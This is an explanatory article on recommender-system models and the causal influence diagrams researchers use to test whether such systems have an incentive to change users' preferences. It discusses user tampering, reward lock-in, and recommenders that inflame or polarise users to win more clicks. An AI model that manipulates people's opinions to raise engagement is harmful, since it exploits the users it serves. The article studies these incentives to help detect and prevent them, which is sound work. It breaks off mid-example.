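# Fixed and influenceable user preferences in models of recommender systems

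## Recommender systems and the diagrams used to find their incentives

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (videos, posts, songs, products) to show each user. It uses records of what that user and others did before, and its designers usually judge it by whether the user then clicks, watches, buys or comes back. Whether a user clicks depends on what the user likes, believes or is inclined to click, so anyone who models such a system has to decide how to represent these preferences. They can be fixed, meaning that they affect clicks but nothing in the model changes them, or influenceable, meaning that each recommendation can shift them.

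A model that treats user preferences as fixed cannot show a reason for the recommender to change them, because it assumes they cannot change. If recommendations can change preferences, and later clicks count towards the system's objective, then changing preferences may help the system meet that objective. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering when a recommender does it to increase later engagement. To follow the argument, a reader needs to know roughly how engineers build recommenders and how to read causal influence diagrams, which researchers use to infer what a system has an incentive to affect.

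### Three ways to build a recommender

The simplest design treats recommendation as supervised learning, which means learning to predict a label from examples. Each example records a user, their history, an item they were shown and whether they clicked on it. Engineers use many such examples to fit a function p(click | user, item). When the user opens the app, the system computes p for each candidate item and shows the items with the highest values. If a video service computes 0.12 for a cooking clip and 0.07 for a football clip, it ranks the cooking clip higher. Engineers train the function only to predict the logged clicks accurately, so what the user does next week doesn't affect training unless the engineers turn it into a label.

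A click predictor learns only from users' responses to the items a previous system showed, whereas a contextual bandit gathers its own data. In each round, the bandit receives a context (such as who the user is, the time of day, and the device), picks an item, and observes a reward, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. It doesn't observe the rewards the other items would have produced, so it has to balance showing the item with the best record against trying items it has little data on. A news site might show a new headline to a few per cent of visitors until it is clear which kinds of reader click on it, and then show it mainly to them. The standard formulation assumes that the item shown in one round does not affect later contexts.

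Reinforcement learning drops the assumption that recommendations don't affect the user's later state. It usually models the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which for a recommender would be the user's tastes, mood and recent history. The action is the item the system recommends. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, so it can represent how today's recommendation changes the user tomorrow. Each action is followed by a reward, such as 1 for a click. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t.

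The discount factor γ can change which item a system recommends. Suppose a beginner's guitar lesson gets a click 30% of the time and a music video 40%, and the next recommendation gets a click 60% of the time after the lesson and 40% after the video. Over two steps, the expected number of discounted clicks is 0.3 + 0.6γ for the lesson and 0.4 + 0.4γ for the video, so a system that maximizes this number recommends the lesson whenever γ is above 0.5. A system that counts only the immediate click (γ = 0) always recommends the video.

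In practice, no recommender can observe the full state, so designers replace it with a summary of what the recommender does observe, which is clicks and viewing times. It cannot observe the user's preferences, which is one reason it is so easy to leave them out of the model or treat them as constant.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram (CID) shows which paths from a recommendation to a reward run through the user, which is not obvious from the five components of an MDP. Influence diagrams were first used to help people make hard decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems that are good at maximising an objective.

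The diagram is a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows in which following the arrows never leads from a node back to itself. Most of what follows relies on directed paths, which *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines as paths whose arrows all point the same way. For example, A → B → C is a directed path, but A ← B → C is not.

The arrows represent causal influence, not correlation. Kaddour and colleagues explain the difference with a garden sprinkler. Seeing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes is evidence about the season, because the season affects how long people water, but switching it on yourself gives you no such evidence. The distinction also matters for recommendation logs. Users who saw many cycling videos probably like cycling more than other users do, but partly because the old system sent those videos to people who already liked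 cycling. An arrow from recommendations to preferences should represent only the effect of *showing* the videos.

A CID has three types of node. A decision node represents what the agent (here, the recommender) chooses. Utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum the agent maximises, and no arrows leave them. All other nodes are structure nodes. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link, and it means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it chooses. The agent does not observe a structure node that has no link to the decision. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The best intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on a step count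 from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has an information link to the decision from the step count but not from physical activity. Click history plays a similar role for a recommender, as an observed proxy for the user's preferences.

To add numbers to the diagram, one gives every node except the decision a structural function, which computes the node's value from the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a random term independent of the other nodes' random terms. Everitt and colleagues call the result a structural causal influence model. A policy supplies the decision node's function, and the model then determines the probability of every outcome. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected total utility. To represent an intervention, one replaces a node's function with a constant and recomputes the nodes downstream.

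*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes several kinds of incentive with an example from outside recommendation. A lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online, and the utility is students' test performance. The decision affects performance directly, since students can watch the recording, and indirectly, since fewer may come to class. Attendance also depends on how many graduate students are in the class, which the lecturer knows, and on whether students fall ill, which the lecturer cannot know in advance. The lecturer has also just read the reviews of a recent paper, which have nothing to do with the class.

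### The instrumental control incentive

Some variables affect the agent's utility, and the agent's decision affects some variables. An instrumental control incentive concerns variables for which both hold: the decision can change the utility *by way of* the variable. To say this exactly, Everitt and colleagues use a nested counterfactual. Write X_d for the value that X would take if the decision were d. Write U_{X_d} for the utility that results when X takes that value while everything else proceeds from the decision actually made. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, in a context c (what the agent has observed), if every optimal policy satisfies

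E[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E[U | c].

In the 2020 paper by Carey and colleagues, the two sides must differ for at least one alternative decision d, in at least one context with positive probability.

The incentive is present if expected utility would change when the agent acted as it does now but the variable X took the value it would have had under a different decision. The decision then affects utility through X. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes this with two copies of the decision, one that influences the world only through X and one that influences it in all other ways. The incentive is present if the first copy affects utility. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) applies the idea to a recommender by considering how many clicks the default posts would get if a different selection of posts had formed the user's opinions.

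In a version of the lecture example with invented numbers, attendance is 90% if the lecture stays offline and 60% if a recording goes online. The average test score is 30, plus 50 times attendance, plus 20 if there is a recording. The score is 30 + 45 = 75 offline and 30 + 30 + 20 = 80 online, so the optimal decision is to go online. If there were a recording but attendance stayed at 90%, the score would be 30 + 45 + 20 = 95. No available decision produces that combination, but because 95 differs from 80, there is an instrumental control incentive on attendance.

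The optimal decision here lowers attendance, which the lecturer accepts for the sake of the recording. The inequality shows that the path through attendance matters to the score, but not whether the best decision raises or lowers attendance, or whether changing attendance was the purpose of the decision. "Incentive" is therefore perhaps slightly too strong a word, which matters when the variable is somebody's opinions.

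The definition also excludes side effects. If an optimal policy predictably changes X but the change has no effect on the utility, there is no instrumental control incentive on X, however large or unwelcome the change. Carey defines a broader notion, the impact incentive, which covers both instrumental changes and side effects. A recommender could therefore alter its users' preferences a good deal without having an instrumental control incentive on them.

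Finding the incentive from its definition requires all the structural functions, which nobody has for a real recommender. The framework is useful mainly because the graph alone can show whether an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a CID with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of structural functions compatible with the graph produces the incentive.

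If the graph has no such path, then either no directed path leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to a utility node. In the first case, changing the decision doesn't change X, so X_d equals X and the utility stays the same. In the second, changing X doesn't change the utility. In both cases the utility is unchanged for every outcome of the random terms, so its average is unchanged too, and the inequality in the definition fails whatever the structural functions are. The test is therefore sound, meaning that it never rules out an incentive that exists. Conversely, for any graph that has the path, Everitt and colleagues show how to construct structural functions under which the two sides of the inequality differ. So no sound test that uses only the graph could rule out the incentive for more variables.

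An instrumental control incentive is easily confused with value of control, an older idea. A variable has value of control if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by choosing that variable's structural function as well as its own policy, whether or not the agent has any means of influencing the variable. The lecturer would gain by controlling student illness but cannot influence it, so illness can have value of control but cannot have an instrumental control incentive. To test for value of control graphically, one deletes the information links from observations that cannot help the agent, then checks for a directed path from X to a utility node. No path from the decision to X is needed. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues called this broader notion an "intervention incentive". Carey and colleagues objected that it overstates what shapes an agent's policy, since by that standard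 a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even when it has no way to bring this about.

A response incentive runs in the opposite direction, from the world to the decision. It exists on X when every optimal policy responds to X, meaning that some intervention on X would change the decision. In the lecture example, the number of graduate students can have a response incentive because the lecturer knows it and it affects attendance. Illness cannot, because the lecturer does not find out in time, and neither can the paper reviews, which the lecturer knows but has no use for. On the graph, one again deletes the useless information links and then looks for a directed path from X to the decision. The distinction matters for recommenders because designers want recommendations that respond to a user's interests but generally do not want recommendations that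 work by changing them.

### Two limits of the path test

A graph can admit an incentive that is absent from a particular model with that graph. If attendance in the lecture example had no effect on test scores, so that the 50 became 0, the graph would still have its path through attendance. But the score with the recording would be 50 whatever attendance would have been, so there would be no incentive. A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or whether it outweighs others, and Everitt and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of the approach. The definition also concerns optimal policies, and a trained system may fall well short of one. Limited computing power and the choice of learning algorithm also affect behaviour.

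The test is therefore much more informative when it clears a variable than when it flags one. But someone who leaves out an arrow that exists in the world can validly prove from the graph that an incentive is absent when it is actually present. Everitt and colleagues are somewhat reassured that many arrows follow directly from how the designers set up the agent and its objective. This is true of a recommender's arrow from clicks to utility, but an arrow from recommendations to preferences is a claim about people, and its truth doesn't depend on how the designers draw the graph.

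The theorem is also limited to graphs with one decision. That is enough for supervised learning and contextual bandits, but a recommender that plans over a month makes many decisions, which must be reduced to one before the test can be applied. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to do this, each with drawbacks. The first treats today's recommendation as the decision and assumes that all later recommendations follow a fixed rule, which makes them structure nodes. But later policies do adapt. The incentive is defined using a hypothetical change to the environment, and it is not obvious why the later policy should stay the same under that change. The second treats the choice of the whole policy as a single decision made at the outset, which is how the theorem applies to an MDP. This works only when there is a single agent, and it no longer shows which recommendation the incentive belongs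 to.

Reducing a diagram carelessly can hide an incentive. In actor-critic designs, which are common in reinforcement learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them, and the critic learns to predict the reward that follows. If the diagram shows only the actor, with the critic's score as its utility, no directed path runs from the actor's action through the state of the world to that utility, so the test finds no instrumental control incentive on the state. Yet, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic's scores already reflect how the state affects reward. A ranking model trained against a learned estimate of long-term engagement has much the same structure, so a diagram of the ranking model alone could miss an incentive in the same way.

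## Where recommender designs assume fixed preferences

Several standard recommendation methods use formulas with no term for how a recommendation could change the user. The engineers who designed them wanted accurate predictions and mostly weren't considering incentives.

### A constant vector for each user

Matrix factorisation is the plainest case. It became the most popular approach in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how Netflix customers would rate films. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, mostly empty because any one person rates only a few films. To fill the gaps, the method gives every item i a list of numbers q_i and every user u a list p_u of the same length. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, write the predicted rating as

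r̂_ui = q_iᵀp_u,

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the first number stood for action and the second for romance, a film at (0.9, 0.1) and a user at (2, −1) would give 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. In practice nobody decides what the numbers stand for. Training picks the vectors that make the squared prediction errors small, with a penalty on large entries to avoid fitting noise. Fuller versions add the average rating and corrections for generous raters and well-liked films.

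The vector p_u represents the user's preferences and does not depend on time, so ratings from 2001 and 2005 both count as evidence about the same p_u. A company can refit the vectors every night, which changes p_u between training runs, but each run still assumes that the user's preferences stayed constant over the whole rating history.

Koren and his co-authors knew that tastes change, and mention a fan of psychological thrillers who prefers crime dramas a year later. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, therefore makes each entry of the user vector a function of the date t:

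p_u(t) = p_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + p_{u,t}.

The first term is constant. The second is a gradual trend, in which dev_u(t) measures how far t lies before or after the user's average rating date and α_u sets the trend's direction and speed. The last term corrects for a single day. Item vectors stay constant, on the grounds that films don't change.

Everything on the right-hand side depends on the user and the date, not on what the system showed. The model therefore treats preferences as self-drifting, meaning that they change over time but not in response to recommendations. Suppose Netflix had spent 2004 recommending crime dramas to a thriller fan, who came to like them. The fitted trend would rise for crime dramas and describe this user's ratings well. But the fitted model would predict the same 2005 tastes had Netflix recommended comedies that year instead, because the formula has no input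 for recommendations.

Koren's full model contains a term for the set of films a user has rated, whatever the ratings were, because the choice of what to rate is itself informative. That set partly reflects past recommendations, so the *estimate* of the user depends on them. But the model uses the term only as evidence of the user's tastes. Time-aware factorisation remains an active topic, and *Discrete-event Tensor Factorization* (2025) gives growing older and picking up new interests as reasons why a user's taste might change.

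### Bandits and the visitor who happens to arrive

A contextual bandit learns from people's responses to its own choices, so it might seem better able to detect its effect on them. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) presents one designed to choose the lead article on Yahoo's front page. The simpler version of its algorithm, LinUCB, describes each visitor by six numbers x, five for how well the visitor fits each of five groups of readers and one constant. It estimates a vector θ_a for each article a and treats the chance of a click as xᵀθ_a. It then shows the article with the highest estimated chance plus a bonus for uncertainty, so that articles with little data get tried.

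The assumption about users enters through the standard of success. Li and colleagues want the algorithm to have low regret, which over T visits is

R(T) = E[Σ r_{t,a*_t}] − E[Σ r_{t,a_t}].

Here r_{t,a} is 1 if the visitor at trial t clicks on article a and 0 otherwise, a_t is the article the algorithm shows, and a*_t is the one with the highest expected payoff for that visitor. The comparison takes the visitor as given. If showing different articles last week would have made the visitor click more today, the lost clicks don't count as regret. Li and colleagues say their analysis remains valid when visitors' features shift over time, so users may change, but the benchmark doesn't account for the algorithm's part in changing them.

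Li and colleagues' test of LinUCB also leaves out the influence of recommendations on preferences. For a random sample of page views in May 2009, Yahoo showed a randomly chosen article and recorded whether the visitor clicked. To evaluate an algorithm, Li and colleagues keep only the logged views where it would have chosen the article Yahoo showed. If the views are independent draws from one distribution, the click rate on those they keep is an unbiased estimate of the algorithm's click rate in live use. On this measure, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that used no information about the visitor. But the people in the log had not spent a week seeing LinUCB's choices. If doing so would have changed what they clicked on, the estimate would be wrong, and the log would not show the error.

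### What designers gain from the assumption

There is a good case for leaving influence out if the goal is to predict the next rating. Koren had more than 100 million ratings from about half a million Netflix customers, but the average customer had rated films on only 40 different days. That is little evidence for estimating how one customer's preference vector drifts, and much less for estimating how each of thousands of films would change it. Koren doesn't try to forecast how a user's taste will drift, which he thinks is probably too difficult with so little data. The dataset also lists what customers rated and when, but not what Netflix had recommended to them.

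Old ratings are useful too. Koren tried giving them less weight than recent ones, but his predictions got worse the faster the weight decayed and were best with no decay at all. His explanation is that old preferences persist and that old ratings also contain information about how films relate to one another.

Assuming fixed preferences also reduces computation. One common way to train matrix factorisation holds the item vectors fixed while it solves for the user vectors, then does the reverse. Each user's vector can be computed independently, so the work is easy to divide among many machines. LinUCB's computation grows only in proportion to the number of articles. Koren's drifting parameters roughly double the training time, and a model of influence would also have to track the sequence of items each user saw.

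Modeling drift that depends only on the date is enough to improve accuracy. With 200 numbers per user, Koren's model has a root-mean-square error of 0.8911 stars without dates and 0.8799 with them, a large gain by the standards of the competition. Some of this gain may not reflect changing tastes, since people also come to use the star scale differently and members of a household share accounts. A version without taste vectors, using only averages and rating habits that vary over time, had an error of 0.9555, close to the 0.9514 of Netflix's own recommender.

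This kind of test also gives designers no reason to model influence. The test ratings come later than the training ratings, but customers gave them while using whatever recommender Netflix was then running. A model that could correctly predict how a different recommender would influence customers would therefore score no better. Koren did consider that recommendations had affected the data. The average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004, and one of his hypotheses is that Netflix, whose suggestions drove 60% of rentals, had become better at matching people with films. That would have changed what people watched, but not necessarily their tastes.

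### Four places to hold preferences fixed

The claim that a recommender system assumes fixed preferences can refer to an analyst's diagram of the system, the learner's model of the user, the simulated users the learner trains on, or the objective. The assumption can appear in any one of these without the others.

An analyst who omits the arrow from recommendations to preferences changes the result of the path test and nothing about the system. The learner's model, such as the vector p_u or LinUCB's six numbers, limits which strategies the learner can represent and how easily training finds them. It doesn't settle whether a strategy that changes users would pay. That depends on how the users respond, whether they are real or simulated, and on which responses the objective counts. (A system that plans by running its own model forward is using that model as its simulated user, so there the two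 coincide.)

Q-learning makes the difference easy to see. It is a reinforcement learning method that maintains an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, train such a learner to recommend political posts. Its state consists of six counts: how many left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts it has shown the user, and how many of each kind the user has clicked. There is no variable for preferences, and Kasirzadeh and Evans, drawing on a survey of the field, say that it is standard for reinforcement learning recommenders not to model them explicitly.

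The guitar lesson and music video from the previous section show how a system can account for changes in those missing preferences. Suppose a Q-learner's state counts only the lessons and videos it has shown and the clicks on each, and it trains on live users who click at the same rates as in that example. After enough sessions, it estimates that the best next action is worth 0.6 on average after one lesson and 0.4 after one video. With γ = 0.9, its estimates for the opening move approach 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.84 for the lesson and 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76 for the video, so it opens with the lesson. The system has no variable for interest in the guitar, but the count of lessons serves as a proxy because it identifies the users whom a lesson has affected.

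If the same learner, with the same counts, trains on simulated users who click the second recommendation 40% of the time regardless of the first, opening with the lesson has a value of only 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66, so the system opens with the video. It would also open with the video if it interacted with live users but its second reward came from a frozen click model, a predictor fitted to their original tastes, instead of from their actual clicks. Changing either the simulated users or the objective reverses the decision, although the learner's state is the same.

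Recommending a guitar lesson could also raise later clicks without changing the user's preferences, because the user's response shows whether they like the guitar and so helps the system choose the next item. The Q-learner's estimate includes both this gain and any gain from changing preferences, and we can't tell from the estimate alone how much comes from each. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their learner on simulated users whose click probabilities shift in response to recommendations, so the learner could gain by shifting them.

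Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that reinforcement learning recommenders that maximise total clicks have to learn, at least implicitly, how their recommendations alter the user's state of mind, because each click reflects that state at the time.

Carroll and his co-authors also give a reason not to rely on a fixed objective for complete protection. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, in which case he loses interest in them. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and the objective scores every later step by his starting preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him the theories indefinitely. They call this reward lock-in. Under the definition of an instrumental control incentive, it is a side effect on preferences, because the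 objective would give the same score whether or not Bob kept believing the theories. Anyone who thinks he would be better off without them would probably still object.

### Models in which recommendations move the user

To study influence, researchers have to include it in the model. RecSim, a simulation platform that Google researchers published in 2019, lets a designer give each simulated user a state and a rule for how recommendations change it. SlateQ, a method from the same year for recommending several items at once, was tested on simulated users whose interests shift with what they consume. In such simulators, a person writes the rule by hand. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning the rule from records of past interactions instead.

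Another line of work borrows from the mathematics of opinion dynamics, which describes how people's views change as they meet other views. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, represent an opinion as a number x between −1 and 1 and a recommendation as a number u on the same scale. For a user without a social network, the opinion after a click is

x_k = αx_0 + βx_{k−1} + (1 − α − β)u_{k−1},

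a weighted average of the user's original opinion, their latest opinion and the item they clicked. Without a click, the last term drops out and the other two weights scale up to sum to 1.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, for instance, a user who starts at 0 and clicks on an item at 1 at every step moves to 0.2, then 0.26, and settles near 0.29. If they stop clicking, the opinion falls to about 0.11 after one step and 0.04 after two. Recommendations therefore have only a limited and temporary effect on a solitary user in this model. Both properties come from the permanent pull of x_0, which Mollabagher and Naghizadeh justify by the psychological idea that people return to a baseline.

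In one model, users try to protect themselves by clicking less whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it began. If the recommendations and the opinions of a user's contacts are far enough from the user's initial opinion, the probability of clicking falls to zero in the long run, and the recommender loses its direct influence. It can still influence the user indirectly through contacts who keep clicking, because in the full model people influence one another whether or not they click.

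Mollabagher and Naghizadeh point out that earlier models of this kind often let every recommendation shift the user's opinion, whether or not the user clicks on it. If exposure alone changes users, as it does for the simulated users of Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender can influence them with items they almost never click. If only clicks change users, the recommender first has to find something they will click on.

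*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds content creators, whose opinions drift towards those of the audience the recommender sends them. Each user's next opinion mixes their original opinion, the opinions of the people they follow and that of the creator they have just consumed. A recommender that greedily matches content to each user's current opinion leads the creators to form clusters. The proposed remedy is for the recommender to take account of the people around each user in the social network. Including a wider circle of people produces fewer clusters but lowers users' satisfaction.

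In both models the researchers write the recommender's rule themselves, so the results show what a given rule does to opinions, but not that a system trained to maximise clicks would arrive at that rule. The models differ in how they score a change of opinion. Schüepp and colleagues measure satisfaction by how close the content is to the user's current opinion, so a user who drifts towards the content scores as more satisfied, just as if the system had found content that suited them better. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh subtract a penalty from the user's utility for ending up far from their original opinion. This penalty does not apply to the platform, whose payoff is the average click rate.

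## How the preference node changes the incentive verdict

Whether the path test finds an incentive to change users can depend on a single arrow. Four diagrams of the same recommender illustrate this. Its software and objective stay the same, but the user has no preferences in the first, fixed preferences in the second, preferences that drift on their own in the third, and influenceable preferences in the fourth.

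At each step x, the recommender has a record S(x) of the items it has shown this user and which of them the user clicked. It picks an item A(x), the user clicks or doesn't, and the updated record is S(x+1). The reward R(x) is 1 if the update includes a click and 0 otherwise, and the objective is the sum of these rewards over many steps. The path test requires a single decision, so A(x) is the decision and later recommendations follow a fixed rule that depends on the record.

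### Leaving preferences out

Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a diagram they call naive, which copies the parts of the MDP straight into a graph. Arrows run from the record S(x) and the item A(x) to the next record, S(x+1), and from both records to the reward R(x). An information link runs from S(x) to A(x).

In this diagram, a recommendation can lead to reward in two ways. On the path A(x) → S(x+1) → R(x), the user clicks on the item immediately. On the path A(x) → S(x+1) → S(x+2) → R(x+1), the item affects the next reward through the record. For example, a click on a cycling video is evidence about what to show next. Kasirzadeh and Evans count any path that runs only through records as intended and safe, because designers want the system to produce records with many clicks.

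By that rule, every path in the naive diagram is safe, because the paths run only through records. But this is not evidence that the recommender lacks an incentive to change preferences, because the diagram omits preferences and the path test can only rule out an incentive to change variables that the diagram includes.

Even without a preference node, the arrow from S(x+1) to S(x+2) may still include the effect of preferences. Suppose that angry posts make people click more on whatever they see next. Users whose records list many angry posts will then click more, so the rule that produces the next record from the last one will include the effect of anger, although no node represents it. The Q-learner in the guitar example gained from a count of lessons in the same way. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is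 a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) discuss how to choose variables in *Discovering Agents*, a paper on how to tell from experiments which parts of a system are agents. They recommend including the aspects of the environment that the modeller is concerned about, and give a user's preferences as one example. They also want it to be clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. Click records easily meet this second requirement, but preferences meet it less well because nobody knows how to set a person's opinion to a chosen value while leaving everything else about the person alone. This difficulty is probably part of the reason modellers so often merge preferences into the record.

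### Why a hidden variable is needed

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a thought experiment to show what the naive diagram lacks. Two university students, Alice and Bob, have just joined a media platform. The platform has recommended the same three articles about student politics to both, and both have clicked on all three, so their records are identical. But Alice clicked because politics interests her, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. If the platform now recommends an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely than Bob to click on it.

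In the naive diagram, the next record depends only on the last record and the item, so Alice and Bob must have the same chance of clicking. Suppose the true chances are 60% for Alice and 20% for Bob, and that users like each of them are equally common. A system with only the records would estimate 40% for both. This is correct on average, which may be enough for predicting clicks, but the diagram leaves out one cause of those clicks.

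Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable θ for the interests and opinions that the user's recorded behaviour does not capture. An arrow runs from θ(x) to the next record, S(x+1), because interests affect clicks. There is no information link from θ(x) to A(x), because the recommender cannot observe θ. A more detailed record would distinguish Alice from Bob somewhat better, but Kasirzadeh and Evans don't think any practical redesign of the record could easily remove the need for θ.

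The thought experiment shows that something outside the record affects clicks, but not that recommendations affect that something. Alice may have followed politics since she was twelve, and Bob may never come to care about it whatever the platform shows him. Their story is a good reason to add a preference node, but it is compatible with fixed preferences, and an incentive arises only with the further assumption that recommendations influence preferences.

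### Fixed and self-drifting preferences

With fixed preferences, the diagram has one node θ, with an arrow to every record after the first recommendation. A directed path runs from θ through the records to the rewards, so preferences strongly affect how well the recommender does. But no arrow leads into θ, so no path can run from the recommendation through θ to a reward. The test therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on preferences, whatever numbers are chosen.

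The recommender can still have a response incentive on θ. As in ordinary personalisation, preferences affect earlier clicks, which are in the record the recommender uses to choose the next item.

Fixed preferences can also have value of control, since a user who clicked on everything would be worth more to the system than one who clicks on little. Everitt and colleagues make this point about a user's original opinions, which affect clicks but form before the recommender's decision, so the decision cannot change them. Testing for value of control would therefore flag a recommender even if its users' preferences could not change.

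A model with self-drifting preferences replaces θ with a series θ(x), θ(x+1), θ(x+2) and so on, with an arrow from each to the next and from each to the record that follows it. What people click on changes as they grow older, change jobs and follow elections. The recommender gains by keeping up with these changes, but it can't influence them. Since no arrow leads from a recommendation to any of the θ nodes, the test gives the same result as for fixed preferences.

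Change over time is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an incentive. A person's taste might stay the same for decades if left alone and still be influenceable, because a week of unusual recommendations could shift it.

### The arrow from recommendations to preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans's extended diagram has an arrow from each recommendation A(x) to the user's next preferences, θ(x+1). They justify it with the intuitive idea that what people read may change their interests. They don't propose a model of how this happens. They also allow θ to depend on its whole past as well as on its latest value.

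This arrow completes the path

A(x) → θ(x+1) → S(x+2) → R(x+1).

The path begins with today's item, A(x), which changes the user's interests to θ(x+1). The recommender then shows its next item, A(x+1), and the changed interests affect whether the user clicks on it. The record S(x+2) includes the result, and the reward R(x+1) comes from comparing that record with the one before. The reward for today's item, R(x), is not on the path, because the user has already clicked or not by the time their interests change. Longer paths pass through θ(x+2), θ(x+3) and so on before they reach a record, so a change in interests could increase the reward many recommendations later.

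The theorem of Everitt and colleagues implies that the extended diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on θ(x+1). Kasirzadeh and Evans make the stronger claim that the incentive is present, because they define it by the path alone. They also call θ exogenous, meaning that it is not part of the MDP. The term can be confusing because exogenous variables in causal models normally have no causes inside the model, while θ is an ordinary structure node in the diagram with an arrow from the recommendation.

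Changing the reward doesn't necessarily remove the path. In a variation, Kasirzadeh and Evans reward the recommender for something the record omits, such as how long the user spends on an article after clicking. They add a second hidden variable for the interests that affect reading time, and recommendations influence it just as they influence θ.

Carey and colleagues name two conditions for an incentive on opinions: the content must influence the user's opinions, and the updated opinions must influence the objective. The second condition has two parts, because opinions affect the objective only through clicks. An incentive therefore requires an arrow from recommendations to preferences, an arrow from preferences to later clicks, and a reward that counts those clicks. If recommendations don't affect preferences, the preferences are fixed or self-drifting. If preferences don't affect later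 clicks, or the objective doesn't count those clicks, the recommender may still change users' preferences, but only as a side effect that doesn't increase its reward. Designers directly control only the reward, since the two arrows depend on how people react to what they see.

Leaving preferences out of the reward does not necessarily remove the incentive to influence them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explains that an incentive to control a sensitive part of the environment can arise indirectly when that part interacts with the rest. The recommender's reward here depends only on click records, but the recommender has an incentive to influence preferences because they affect those records.

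| Preferences in the diagram | Arrows at the preference node | Path from recommendation through preferences to reward | Instrumental control incentive on preferences | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | No such node | Not testable, though the path A(x) → S(x+1) → S(x+2) → R(x+1) may include the effect | No verdict | No verdict |
| Fixed | θ → every later record | None, because no arrow leads into θ | Ruled out | Possible |
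| Self-drifting | θ(x) → θ(x+1) and θ(x) → S(x+1) | None, because only earlier preferences lead into θ(x+1) | Ruled out | Possible |
| Influenceable | The self-drifting arrows and A(x) → θ(x+1) | A(x) → θ(x+1) → S(x+2) → R(x+1) | Admitted | Possible |

### Original and influenced opinions

Everitt and colleagues draw a recommender with far fewer nodes. Their system chooses a series of posts as a single decision, and its utility is the user's clicks. Two nodes represent the user's original opinions, before the posts, and influenced opinions, after them. The recommender observes neither, so it relies on a model of the original opinions, which has an information link to the decision. The original opinions and the posts both affect the influenced opinions, and the influenced opinions and the posts both affect the clicks.

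The diagram needs two opinion nodes because the user's opinions affect which posts the system chooses, and the posts affect the user's opinions. With a single opinion node, the arrows for these two effects would form a loop, which a causal influence diagram does not allow. A modeller using one node would have to drop an arrow, and dropping the one from posts to opinions would make preferences fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoid the loop by giving θ a separate node at every step.

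In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, only influenced opinions and clicks lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility, so these are the only structure or utility nodes that can have an instrumental control incentive. Original opinions and the model of them can have value of control, but the choice of posts cannot alter either. Original opinions can also have a response incentive in this diagram, because they affect the model, which affects the choice of posts.

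The diagram therefore separates two things a recommender can do. It can adapt posts to a user's interests, which is a response to original opinions, or it can polarise users so that they click more predictably, which means controlling influenced opinions. A diagram with one fixed opinion node could represent only the first.

Everitt and colleagues suggest one way the incentive could arise. It may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so the system may get more clicks if it first shows posts that provoke strong emotions. They also discuss a variant that rewards the system for predicted clicks instead of true ones. With true clicks, the system can affect its reward by influencing the user's opinions, and whether it gains from doing so depends on the model's numerical values.

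### An example with two posts

Suppose a recommender shows a user two posts and maximises the expected number of clicks. The first post can be calm or inflaming, and the second is the same in either case. In this invented example, the user clicks on a calm first post with probability 0.5 and on an inflaming one with probability 0.3. A calm user clicks on the second post with probability 0.5, and an inflamed user with probability 0.8.

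If opinions are fixed, a calm user stays calm whatever the recommender shows. Suppose instead that opinions are influenceable, and that an inflaming first post always leaves the user inflamed while a calm one never does.

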